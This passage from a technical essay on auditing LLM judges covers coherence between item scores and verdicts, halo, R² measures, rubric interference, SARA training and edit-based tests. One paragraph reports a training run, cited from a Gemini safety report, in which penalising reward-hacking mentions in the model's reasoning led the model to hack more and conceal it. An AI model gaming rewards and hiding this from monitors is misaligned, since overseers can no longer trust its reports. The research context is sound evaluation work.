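These rewards compare the judge's reasons with human ones, so they don't isolate the effect of making the reasons agree with the verdict. One experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues comes closer to doing so. They added the scores for the reasons and the verdict, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, instead of multiplying them. The judge trained this way gave reasons that contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the multiplied reward. But its average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was slightly higher, at 85.5% against 84.6%.

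The nearest thing to an arithmetic coherence term appears in DeCert, a method that Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, designed to work without human reasons. The judge compares two responses on several weighted criteria, gives its observations and a winner for each, and then states its preference. Language models help to score the result in three ways. Soundness measures whether the judge's claims are true and its conclusions follow from them. Coverage measures whether it addresses the important differences between the responses. Decision support measures whether the results on the criteria favour the verdict. The overall score is

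quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

Let d be 1 for each criterion on which the judge has established that its preferred response is better, 0 for a tie, and −1 if the other response is better. With weights that add up to 1, and in its simplest form,

support = (1 + w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / 2

A criterion that the judge doesn't address counts as −1, because it might favour the other response. In the rice illustration, suppose the judge finds its preferred answer better on accuracy, completeness and tone but worse on clarity. The weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so support is 0.8. If the judge falsely reports that its preferred answer is also clearer, support rises to 1.0.

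Decision support therefore rewards one-sided results, which halo also produces. Soundness is supposed to catch the false claim about clarity, but it uses the same weights. If the checking model gives the claim half credit, soundness falls only to 0.5^0.2, or 0.87. With full coverage in both cases, overall quality still rises from 0.93 to 0.95. Sun and colleagues tested a milder case by adding a true advantage of the rejected response to the judge's reasons. This addition should not have lowered the overall score, but it did so by more than 0.05 in 16.5% of cases.

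One method for training a judge sampled eight judgments for each comparison and used the scores to choose which judgments the judge should imitate and which it should prefer to others. If all eight had the right verdict, only the quality of their reasons separated them. Adding pairs of these all-correct judgments to the training raised the share of comparisons that a Llama-based judge got right in both response orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The judge's reasons also matched human ones better, although the method never used human reasons.

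Sun and colleagues also edited responses to change something important and checked whether the judge's reasons changed accordingly. DeCert raised the share of reasons that did from 64.5% to 88.9% for the Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Among the results from these training studies, this one comes closest to testing the evidence link. The researchers acknowledge that their analyses don't establish whether the reasons reflect how the judge decides.

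Their ablations do not settle whether validity or consistency was responsible, because they didn't train one judge on soundness alone and another on support alone. Instead, they altered 2,000 judgments in known ways and recorded how often each score fell by more than 0.05:

| Alteration | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% |
| Removed important issues | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% |
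| Reversed verdict | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% |

The decision support score almost always changed when a verdict was reversed, but it missed about four in five judgments with invented evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a question asks how long light takes to travel a given distance. The correct answer is about 6.6 hours, but one response says about 5 minutes because of a conversion error. Two sampled judgments prefer the correct response. One identifies the error, while the other calls the 5-minute answer factually correct and prefers the correct response mainly for its presentation. Both score 1.000 for decision support, but their soundness scores are 0.944 and 0.232.

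Another training comparison suggests that support alone is not enough. When the researchers averaged the three scores instead of multiplying them, high support could offset false claims in a judgment. A judge trained this way got 43.0% of RM-Bench comparisons right in both orders, down from 46.7% without the extra pairs. But averaging also lets high soundness offset low support, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

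Even without special training, judges often give reasons that match their verdicts when those verdicts differ from people's. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and twelve AI judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and give reasons for their preferences. They compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers then showed annotators a sample of the judges' reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the responses, and asked which preference each reason expressed. When the judge and the human disagreed, annotators read 87% of the judge's reasons as supporting the judge's verdict and 2% as supporting the human's.

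An automatic classifier, applied to more reasons in six of the languages, recovered the judge's wrong verdict 65.8% of the time. The difference from the human readers' rate seems to come mainly from the classifier's errors, since it recovered 70% of the wrong verdicts on the sample that people read. The reasons did more than restate the preference, because even with explicit preference wording masked, the classifier recovered the wrong verdict 59.0% of the time and the human verdict 22.5%.

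A verdict counts as wrong here if it differs from the human label. Only one annotator labelled each comparison before a reviewer checked it, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible. However, the judges' reasons for wrong verdicts also covered less of what people had written than their reasons for right verdicts did, scoring 21 to 23 out of 100 compared with 36 to 39.

These judges weren't trained with a coherence constraint, so the results don't show how such training would affect them. But a check that only compares a judge's reasons with its verdict would pass most of these mistakes. By contrast, when Wang, Wang and colleagues compared critiques with human ones, wrong verdicts almost always came with critiques that failed the comparison.

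### From written reasons to item scores

A reward that depends on what a model writes can change the writing more than the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout.

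That model was not a judge, and the penalty discouraged it from mentioning something, which a coherence constraint doesn't do. In both cases, though, the reward can improve because the text changes, even if the process behind the text does not. For example, a judge can lower its accuracy score to fit a verdict without checking accuracy again.

These results may also not fully apply to item scores, because a judge that chooses its own reasons can stop discussing accuracy, while one with a fixed accuracy criterion still has to score it. If training on verdicts makes that judge check less carefully, its accuracy scores may come to follow its general impression of the response (halo).

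Numbers are also easier to adjust than sentences. In the rice illustration, changing the accuracy score from 3 to 7 takes a single token, and unlike a sentence saying that the storage time is correct, a 7 makes no specific claim that a reader can check against the answer. Prose is also less exact in what it implies. A paragraph that mentions strengths in both responses can support either preference, while scores of 3, 6, 8 and 4 total 5.0 and cannot support a verdict of 8. A coherence constraint therefore puts more pressure on numerical reasons than on written ones, and studies of written reasons may underestimate how much back-fitting occurs with scores.

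No published experiment appears to compare the accuracy of the same judge's item scores after training with and without an arithmetic coherence term. Cao and colleagues varied a consistency bonus, but their models did not score items. Sun and colleagues used a weighted sum over criteria but did not train a judge without it. There is direct evidence that rewarding verdicts alone can make reasons worse, though it comes mainly from one set of experiments on mid-sized models. The claim that a coherence constraint would also make item scores worse, or fail to repair them, is still an inference.

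## Measuring how well item scores predict the verdict

An auditor can start by measuring how closely a judge's verdicts follow its item scores. This requires only a few hundred of the judge's outputs, with no human labels or access to the model's internals. The measurement can expose a judge that ignores its own criteria, but it can't distinguish faithful decomposition from back-fitting, especially if a developer has trained the judge to make its scores and verdicts agree.

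### Regressing the verdict on the items

The auditor fits the same equation that a developer would use to check a list of criteria, but with the judge's own verdicts and item scores instead of human ones. The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their mean)

R² is 1 if the items predict every verdict exactly, and 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) call this measure schematic adherence. They also fit a second equation with squares and products of the item scores, in case the judge combines its criteria in a more complicated way, and keep the higher R².

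They applied it to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. In a single output, the judge compares a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, rating each on a five-step scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. It then reasons about how much each criterion should count for that question and gives an overall verdict on the same scale.

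| Judge | Unexplained | R², items only | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 51.9% | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 70.8% | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

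Adding squares and products of the item scores raised the share of variance explained by less than 0.04 for every judge, so a slightly more complicated formula doesn't account for the missing variance. When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning, its ratings on the five criteria barely predicted its verdict.

### What a low R² shows

A low R² is evidence that the verdict isn't a fixed combination of the reported item scores. It is also evidence against back-fitting to a fixed weighted sum, because a judge that chose its item scores to fit the verdict in that way would produce a high R². In the rice illustration, the judge that reports 3, 6, 8 and 4 with a verdict of 8 is neither computing its verdict from a fixed combination of the scores nor back-fitting the scores to a fixed weighted sum.

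But a judge can get a low R² even when it works out every verdict from its item scores. Feuer and colleagues told their judges to choose the weights afresh for each question, so a judge might count correctness heavily for a medical question and style heavily for a poem. No single set of weights would then fit all its verdicts.

Technical failures may also have contributed. When the software could not find a rating in the output, it recorded "no preference". This happened to 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's item ratings without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. R² falls when an item is wrongly recorded as a tie but the verdict is genuine.

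A missing criterion has the same effect, as with the rice answer that asks for personal data. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats the shortfall, √(1 − R²), as a form of bias and uses it to decide how to adjust the judge's scores. By that standard, a verdict of 2 for the rice answer would count towards the judge's bias, even though the request for personal data justifies it.

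R² also depends on how much the tested responses differ. If the predicted verdicts have a root-mean-square error of 1 point, R² is 0.75 when the actual verdicts have a variance of 4 and 0.2 when they have a variance of 1.25. An auditor who tests the judge only on good answers will probably get a lower R² than one who includes bad ones.

### Newer judges

The four judges are old, and the 2026 paper on bias used the same ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, made a related measurement on 21 judges, including models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The judges gave overall preferences on 50,013 pairs of responses and also compared each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy. For each judge, the researchers fitted

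P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

where each d is a comparison on one attribute and σ converts the sum into a probability. The fitted equations predicted about 82% of the judges' own preferences, where tossing a coin would get 50%. This figure isn't an R², so it can't be set directly beside the earlier ones, but it does suggest that attribute judgments from newer models are fairly good predictors of their verdicts.

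The judges answered each attribute question in a separate call, so the verdict could not have depended on those written answers, yet the answers still predicted it. Accuracy was almost the same whether the researchers used each judge's own attribute comparisons (82.0%) or one common set for all the judges (82.2%). Item scores and verdicts can agree without either affecting the other, because both can follow real features of the responses. Cao, Liu and colleagues therefore say that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation".

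Judges also reached different verdicts when their item answers matched. When two judges agreed on every attribute that both had answered consistently, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

Verdicts can become harder to predict even as they improve. When Cao, Liu and colleagues gave four of the judges a rubric with six of the attributes, those judges' agreement with reference labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, but the share of their verdicts that the original attribute comparisons could predict fell by 2.6 to 3.5 points. The rubric may have changed how the judges assessed the attributes as well as how they weighed them, and the original comparisons would not reflect the changed assessments.

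### A high R² without sensitivity to the traits

The study closest to the question of faithful decomposition is by Bhat and Varma (2026), in *What makes the whole?*. They asked whether judges really build an overall score from its parts or only produce scores that look as if they had. They used four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays, and applied four tests:

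1. Can a combination of the trait scores reproduce the overall score?
2. Is the inferred combination stable, and does it resemble the one people use?
3. Do the trait scores have real diagnostic value?
4. Do the scores respond as they should when someone makes a response worse on one chosen trait?

The judges did very well on the first test, with R² between 0.755 and 0.934. On the second, the researchers compared the judges' ordering of the traits with people's, using Kendall's τ:

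τ = (pairs of traits in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed orderings. The results ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Five traits form ten pairs, so even a τ of 0.20 would mean that the two orderings agree on six pairs and disagree on four.

The fourth test matters most here because it intervenes on the response instead of looking for patterns in the output. It showed that scores can decompose neatly without being causally sensitive to the traits. An auditor who ran only the first test would have passed all of these judges. Bhat and Varma conclude that decomposable output is only weak evidence that the judge composed its verdict from parts.

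They also found that the rubric's structure explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined traits as the choice of model did (η² of 0.384 against 0.022, where η² is the share of the total variation that a factor accounts for). A high R² may therefore mostly reflect the form that the judge fills in. This seems to conflict with Feuer and colleagues' results, where the judges differed enormously under one rubric, but both can be right because η² depends on what the researchers compare. If four models behave alike, the choice among them will account for little variation, even if other models differ widely. It is safest for an auditor to treat an R² as belonging to a judge and a rubric together, and to measure it again when either changes.

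### R² after training with a coherence constraint

Before coherence training, R² at least varies from judge to judge. The training removes most of that variation. When the developer's weights are fixed, the error in predicting a verdict from the weighted total is exactly the gap that the constraint penalises. Fitted weights predict at least as well as the developer's on the same outputs, so

R² ≥ 1 − (average squared gap) / (variance of the verdicts)

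As the gap goes to zero, R² goes to 1, provided the verdicts still vary. If the verdicts have a variance of 4, an average squared gap of 0.25 guarantees an R² of at least about 0.94.

Suppose that the judge in the rice illustration assesses four answers. Each cell gives its item total and then its verdict:

| Answer (invented illustration) | Before training | Trained, faithful | Trained, back-fitted |
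|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with the wrong storage time | 5 and 8 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 8 |
| Correct but dry | 8 and 7 | 8 and 8 | 7 and 7 |
| Mostly wrong | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Adequate | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| R² | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

The table uses the developer's weights. An auditor who fitted new weights to only four answers would get an R² of 1 in every column, because the equation has five adjustable numbers.

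The faithful judge now marks down the wrong storage time and the back-fitted judge does not reveal it, yet R² is 1 for both. It would also be 1 for a judge with complete halo, which gives every item the same score as the verdict. Since all these explanations predict a high R² after this training, a high R² does not favour any of them. It confirms only that the training made the item scores agree with the verdict. A low R² on a new kind of response would still be informative, because it would mean that this agreement had not carried over.

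R² can also rise without any change in the judge. Arena-Hard Auto converts its comparisons into one rating per model with a system like the one used to rank chess players. When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on these ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Each rating pools hundreds of verdicts, which can hide contradictions in individual verdicts. Each set also had only about a dozen models, so an equation with several adjustable weights would fit their ratings fairly well in any case.

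### Correlations between the items

An auditor can also use the same outputs to measure how strongly the item scores correlate with each other. In Feuer and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. That looks like halo, and it makes R² even less informative. If four equally variable items all correlate at 0.93, any one of them explains (1 + 3 × 0.93)/4, or about 95%, of the variance in their average. In the rice illustration, an auditor could then predict a verdict almost perfectly from tone alone. The fitted weights would also mean very little, since moving weight from accuracy to tone would hardly change the predictions.

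The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920 as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of his figures. When one officer rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.51 with those for physique. The last figure is the most suspicious, because there's little reason to expect clever cadets to be so much fitter than the others.

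Some qualities do go together, though. A chatbot that knows about food safety is likely to answer questions about it both accurately and completely. The models behind the correlations of 0.93 included OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and versions of GPT-4. Even a careful judge would have rated OPT-125M far below GPT-4 on correctness, completeness and style.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how much of the relationship between items comes from the responses. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer did or didn't contain, so the correct item scores were known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and got 4.72% of the items wrong. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how far yes-or-no items rise and fall together. In its standardised form, for K items with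 an average correlation of r,

consistency = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct answers, so the judge's 0.52 reflects the test answers rather than the judge. The match was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors came in clusters, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

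Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on correct labels. For a rubric judge, an auditor could have experts score the same responses and compare the correlations in their scores with those in the judge's. Comparing judges on the same responses is also safer than relying on a single figure. Zhu accepts that Feuer and colleagues' fixed benchmark removes the effect of the responses from such comparisons, but warns that clustered errors can still make a less accurate judge look more consistent.

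Even correlated items can each help predict the verdict. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found that its five criteria probably measured only two or three underlying qualities across 210 attempts. Each criterion still contributed to the decision to accept or reject the work, three of them mainly by blocking work near the threshold. Accuracy and clarity scores, for instance, might agree on 95 of 100 answers about rice but differ on the five that could make someone ill.

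Raw correlations can mislead in the opposite direction as well. Reanalysing earlier data, *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* found support for the idea that the observed correlation can be lower than the true one even when halo is present, because raters are imperfect. A simple model makes this clear. Suppose that each item score is the sum of the real quality (variance 1), a general impression with variance h and random error with variance n. If the real qualities have a correlation of ρ and the other parts are independent,

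observed correlation = (ρ + h) / (1 + h + n)

With ρ = 0.6, h = 0.2 and n = 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.44. An auditor who knew the true value was 0.6 might conclude that the judge had no halo.

Researchers who study human raters never fully solved this problem. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) concluded that studies had not separated real relationships between qualities from illusory ones and proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

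### Taking real quality out of the correlations

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, attempted this separation for AI judges. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges, six of them Claude models, then scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

A statistical model first uses all the scores together to estimate how good each essay is, how severe each judge is and how hard each competency is. These estimates give an expected score for every judge, essay and competency. The next step is to calculate

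residual = (actual score − expected score) / expected standard deviation

Finally, the halo measure for each judge is the average correlation between its residuals on different competencies, taken over the ten pairs. It rises when a judge that scores an essay above expectation on one competency tends to do the same on the rest. An essay that is good in every respect doesn't raise it, because its expected scores are already high, and neither does a judge that is harsh with everyone.

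The judges' raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Their residual correlations averaged 0.26, so much of the raw correlation may have come from real differences between essays. The residual correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with the Claude models between 0.15 and 0.22. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with human total scores (0.47 to 0.56), so checking totals would not have revealed which judges had the most halo.

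Whether 0.26 is a lot depends on how people do. Sunkavalli made two comparisons with trained human raters:

| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on Portuguese essays, people on two sets of English essays | 0.15–0.49 | 0.00–0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Added later: both on the first English set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Added later: both on the second English set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

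In the planned comparison, the judges' average halo exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by just over the 0.10 that the plan required. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same traits, the result reversed, and no judge had more halo than the more affected of the two people. Sunkavalli treats the later comparison as the better estimate but leaves the question open, partly because it was added after the first result was known.

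The human figures also rose sharply between the comparisons. The people's scores had not changed, but the model now estimated essay quality from the scores of 11 judges as well. This probably raised the figures because the judges outnumbered the people, so a person who disagreed with them about a whole essay got residuals in the same direction on every trait. The measure can therefore count an independent opinion as halo. Figures from different studies, or from different panels of raters, aren't comparable.

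An auditor of a coherence-trained judge could avoid some of these problems by having the judge score the same responses before and after training, and by taking the expected scores from human experts. Unlike R², the residual correlation can then change when a judge starts back-fitting, but it can either rise or fall.

Take the toy model of the rice judge with the verdict fixed. Suppose that the honest item scores have independent errors with a variance of 1, so the weighted total has an error variance of 0.30, and that the judge's first impression has an independent error variance of u. After the smallest adjustment that makes the items fit the impression, the covariance between the errors in accuracy and completeness changes from zero to

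0.4 × 0.3 × (u − 0.30) / 0.30²

If the impression is less reliable than the honest total, with u = 1, the correlation between those errors rises to 0.48, which looks like halo. If the impression is always right, the correlation falls to −0.70, so an auditor looking only for a rise would miss the back-fitting.

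## Testing item scores by isolating criteria and by editing the response

Statistics on a judge's ordinary output can rise or fall when the judge starts back-fitting. An auditor can learn more by changing the input and recording which item scores change. The isolation test removes all but one criterion from the prompt and leaves the response as it was. The editing test makes the response worse in one respect while keeping the criteria the same.

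### Scoring each criterion alone

The isolation test has five steps:

1. Run the judge as usual and save its item scores and verdict.
2. Ask it to score the same response on one criterion at a time, each in a new call. Keep the criterion's wording and scale, but leave out the other criteria, the weights and any request for a verdict.
3. In another new call, ask only for an overall verdict.
4. Repeat every call a few times to see how much the scores vary by themselves.
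5. Subtract each isolated score from the joint score for the same criterion.

The separate verdict in step 3 is necessary because, after coherence training, the joint verdict V equals the joint total. If s_J stands for the joint item scores and s_I for the isolated ones, then

V − w·s_I = w·s_J − w·s_I

The item scores therefore always seem to have moved exactly as far as the verdict requires, even if they moved at random and the judge simply added them up afterwards. A verdict from its own call avoids this problem, and the auditor can use it to calculate

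share of gap closed = (w·s_J − w·s_I) / (separate verdict − w·s_I)

In the rice illustration, suppose the judge gives the smooth answer with the wrong storage time an 8 when asked only for a verdict:

| Scores (invented illustration) | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Total | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5.0 | – |
| Joint, back-fitted | 7 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8.0 | 100% |
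| Joint, distracted | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.2 | 7% |

A shift towards the separate verdict suggests back-fitting, because the item scores have moved to where they support it. If the shifts have no consistent direction, distraction is more likely, meaning the judge handles each criterion less carefully when it has several to score.

One response proves little, since a random shift goes towards the verdict about half the time. The sample should also include responses whose separate verdict is below their isolated total. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, marked more criteria as met when it assessed several together. If a judge only becomes more lenient, its scores would move towards verdicts above the isolated total, which would look like back-fitting, but away from verdicts below it.

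Random errors can also look like back-fitting. If an isolated score happens to be too low, both the shift and the gap look larger than they are. Measuring the shift with one set of isolated calls and the gap with another removes this effect, but not the effect of errors that the judge repeats every time.

Halo also moves item scores towards the verdict. An auditor can distinguish it from back-fitting by changing the weights in the joint prompt. Suppose the weights of accuracy and tone are swapped, so that tone counts for 0.4 and accuracy for 0.1. The weighted total of the isolated scores is now 5.3, and the smallest adjustment that reaches 8 raises tone by 3.6 and accuracy by 0.9. A general impression gives the judge no reason to change its scores when the weights change. This check works only if the judge uses the weights in the prompt, and a judge trained on one fixed set may ignore them.

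### How much an item score depends on its neighbours

Even judges with no coherence training often change their item scores when other criteria are present. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. Ideally, a judge would give the same answer on a criterion whichever others accompany it. The researchers tested this with four changes to the list, keeping the response the same:

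- Expansion compares the answer on a criterion scored alone with the answer on it in the full list.
- Subsetting compares a short list with a longer one that contains it.
- Reordering presents the same list in different orders.
- Noise injection adds criteria that belong to unrelated conversations.

The researchers applied these tests to four open models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.1-8B. The responses came from HealthBench, which has yes-or-no medical criteria, and from two datasets with graded scores, ResearchQA on scientific questions and FLASK on general instructions. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four, gave the same answers whether it scored the criteria one at a time or all together for only 36% of HealthBench responses. When the researchers repeated evaluations with different random seeds, each model's answers agreed at a rate of at least 0.98, so random variation can't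 explain the difference.

However, the contrast between 36% and 0.98 exaggerates the effect. For the 36% figure, a response fails if even one answer changes, but 88.7% of individual answers stayed the same. If 0.98 also refers to individual answers and changes are independent, all the answers for a response with ten criteria would match in about 82% of repeated runs. Self-agreement may also be high partly because the study used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so changing the seed makes little difference.

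Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones changed about as many of Qwen3-32B's answers as expansion did:

| Change to the list | HealthBench, same answer | HealthBench, whole response identical | ResearchQA, same score | ResearchQA, whole response identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Reordering | 90.0% | 42% | 74.0% | 22% |
| Noise injection | 89.2% | 42% | 72.6% | 20% |

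*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also found that the order of the criteria shifts scores when a prompt covers four or six at once. Reordering the criteria doesn't change the total a response deserves, so much of this shift looks like distraction. An auditor can reduce the problem by averaging joint scores over several orders before comparing them with isolated ones.

Longer lists of criteria made some scores less stable. On ResearchQA, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's isolated and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, agreement between its isolated and joint scores was 89.5% with two criteria and 88.4% with eight, so most of the disagreement appeared after adding just one other criterion.

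One FLASK example shows why an auditor should compare item scores as well as totals. A response filled in a blank about business ethics without citing a source. When Qwen3-14B scored each criterion separately, it gave the response 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it scored them together, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, but comprehension rose and factuality fell. The judge called the idea accurate but unsupported in its isolated analysis, but wrote in its joint analysis that the response gave no factual evidence at all.

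None of these models had learned to match its scores to a verdict, and the joint prompts asked for no overall judgment beyond a list or sum of the item answers, so the study is useful mainly as a baseline. Based on its figures, an auditor can expect roughly one yes-or-no answer in nine, or one graded score in four, to differ between isolated and joint scoring even without back-fitting.

The baseline depends on the judge. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less than the 3-billion-parameter judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found smaller changes in stronger models, and small, mixed effects on accuracy in research tasks. But in the interference study, the larger Qwen3-32B's isolated and joint scores on ResearchQA agreed less often than Qwen3-8B's (72.0% against 77.4%).

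### SARA: training joint scores to match isolated ones

The interference study also introduces a training method, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), whose target is how the judge behaves when it sees one criterion at a time. The method needs no human labels or stronger model.

The judge in training, called the student, first scores a response on the whole list and writes an analysis for each criterion. Software splits the output into these analyses and everything else, including the scores and formatting. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, then reads each analysis as if the prompt had contained only that criterion. Training compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to each next token:

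loss = D₁(student with all criteria, teacher with one criterion) + 0.4 × D₂(student with all criteria, teacher with all criteria)

D₁ (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) and D₂ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measure how much two sets of probabilities differ, and both are zero when the sets match. The first term, the distillation loss, covers only the analyses. It trains the student to write about accuracy, for example, as it would if accuracy were the only criterion. The second term, the preservation loss, covers the scores and formatting. Without it, the student took only tens of training steps to lose the ability to produce structured output.

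SARA thus changes the analysis, which is supposed to change the joint score in turn, and never directly pushes that score to equal the isolated one. The teacher changes slowly to give the student a stable target. After each step, its new weights are a weighted average of 99.9% its old weights and 0.1% the student's. Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.

The table gives the share of responses on which all the isolated and joint scores matched, before and after training:

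| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

SARA did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where agreement on single answers fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers' explanation is that this judge was already fairly consistent there and that yes-or-no answers give a coarser training signal than graded scores. The method also helped little when the judge reasoned at length before answering. In that mode, Qwen3-14B's figure on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%, partly because the reasoning often covered several criteria in one paragraph and the software could not separate them cleanly. This limits the method's use with newer judges, many of which reason at length.

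The researchers also examined attention, a measure of how heavily a model draws on each earlier part of the text, in ten test responses. After SARA, the average attention from one criterion's analysis to another's fell from 0.039 to 0.014. This fits the idea that some interference comes from the judge reading its own remarks about other criteria, though ten responses is a small sample.

Consistency did not always make the judge better. On HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1, itself an imperfect standard, rose from 72.6% to 75.5% in joint scoring, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Before training, Qwen3-8B had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint scoring than in isolated scoring (72.9%), so its isolated answers may have been a poor target. But Llama-3.1-8B had also agreed more often in joint scoring before training and still improved, so the starting figures don't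 predict the result.

### Damaging one quality at a time

The editing test is a more direct check of the evidence link, because the auditor knows what has changed in the response:

1. Choose responses that do well on every criterion, since a low score has little room to fall.
2. Make several copies of each, damaging a different quality in each copy. Make one more copy as a control, reworded without becoming better or worse.
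3. Have people score all the versions without telling them what the edits were for. Their scores show which items ought to change and by how much.
4. Have the judge score each version in its usual joint format, in separate calls.
5. Record the changes in a table with a row for each edit and a column for each criterion.

The control copy matters because a judge can fail in two ways. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality in question and to change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. A judge that never changes its scores meets only the first requirement, and one that reacts to any rewording may meet only the second. Bhat and Varma's edits applied the same idea to single traits.

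The original rice answer is unsuitable because its accuracy score is already 3. Take instead the plain, correct answer from the earlier sample, with scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6 and a total of 7.7. The auditor replaces its storage time with a dangerous one, and the experts agree that this should cost accuracy 4 points and nothing else. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4, so the total should fall by 1.6, to 6.1. These are some of the ways a judge could report that fall:

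| Change in scores (invented illustration) | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Back-fitting, smallest adjustment | −2.13 | −1.60 | −1.07 | −0.53 | −1.6 |
| Back-fitting, whole numbers | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Halo | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

Every row satisfies the coherence constraint and gives the right verdict. The judge detects the error in each case, but in the last three rows it assigns more than half of the deduction to the wrong criteria. A developer reading those scores would spend time improving the answer's completeness, even though the answer left nothing out.

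The whole table of edits by criteria is more informative than a single row. Suppose that each of four edits should cost its own criterion 4 points. A back-fitting judge that makes the smallest adjustment changes item i by −4wᵢwⱼ/‖w‖² when the edit damages quality j:

| Edit (invented illustration) | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong storage time | −2.13 | −1.60 | −1.07 | −0.53 | −1.6 |
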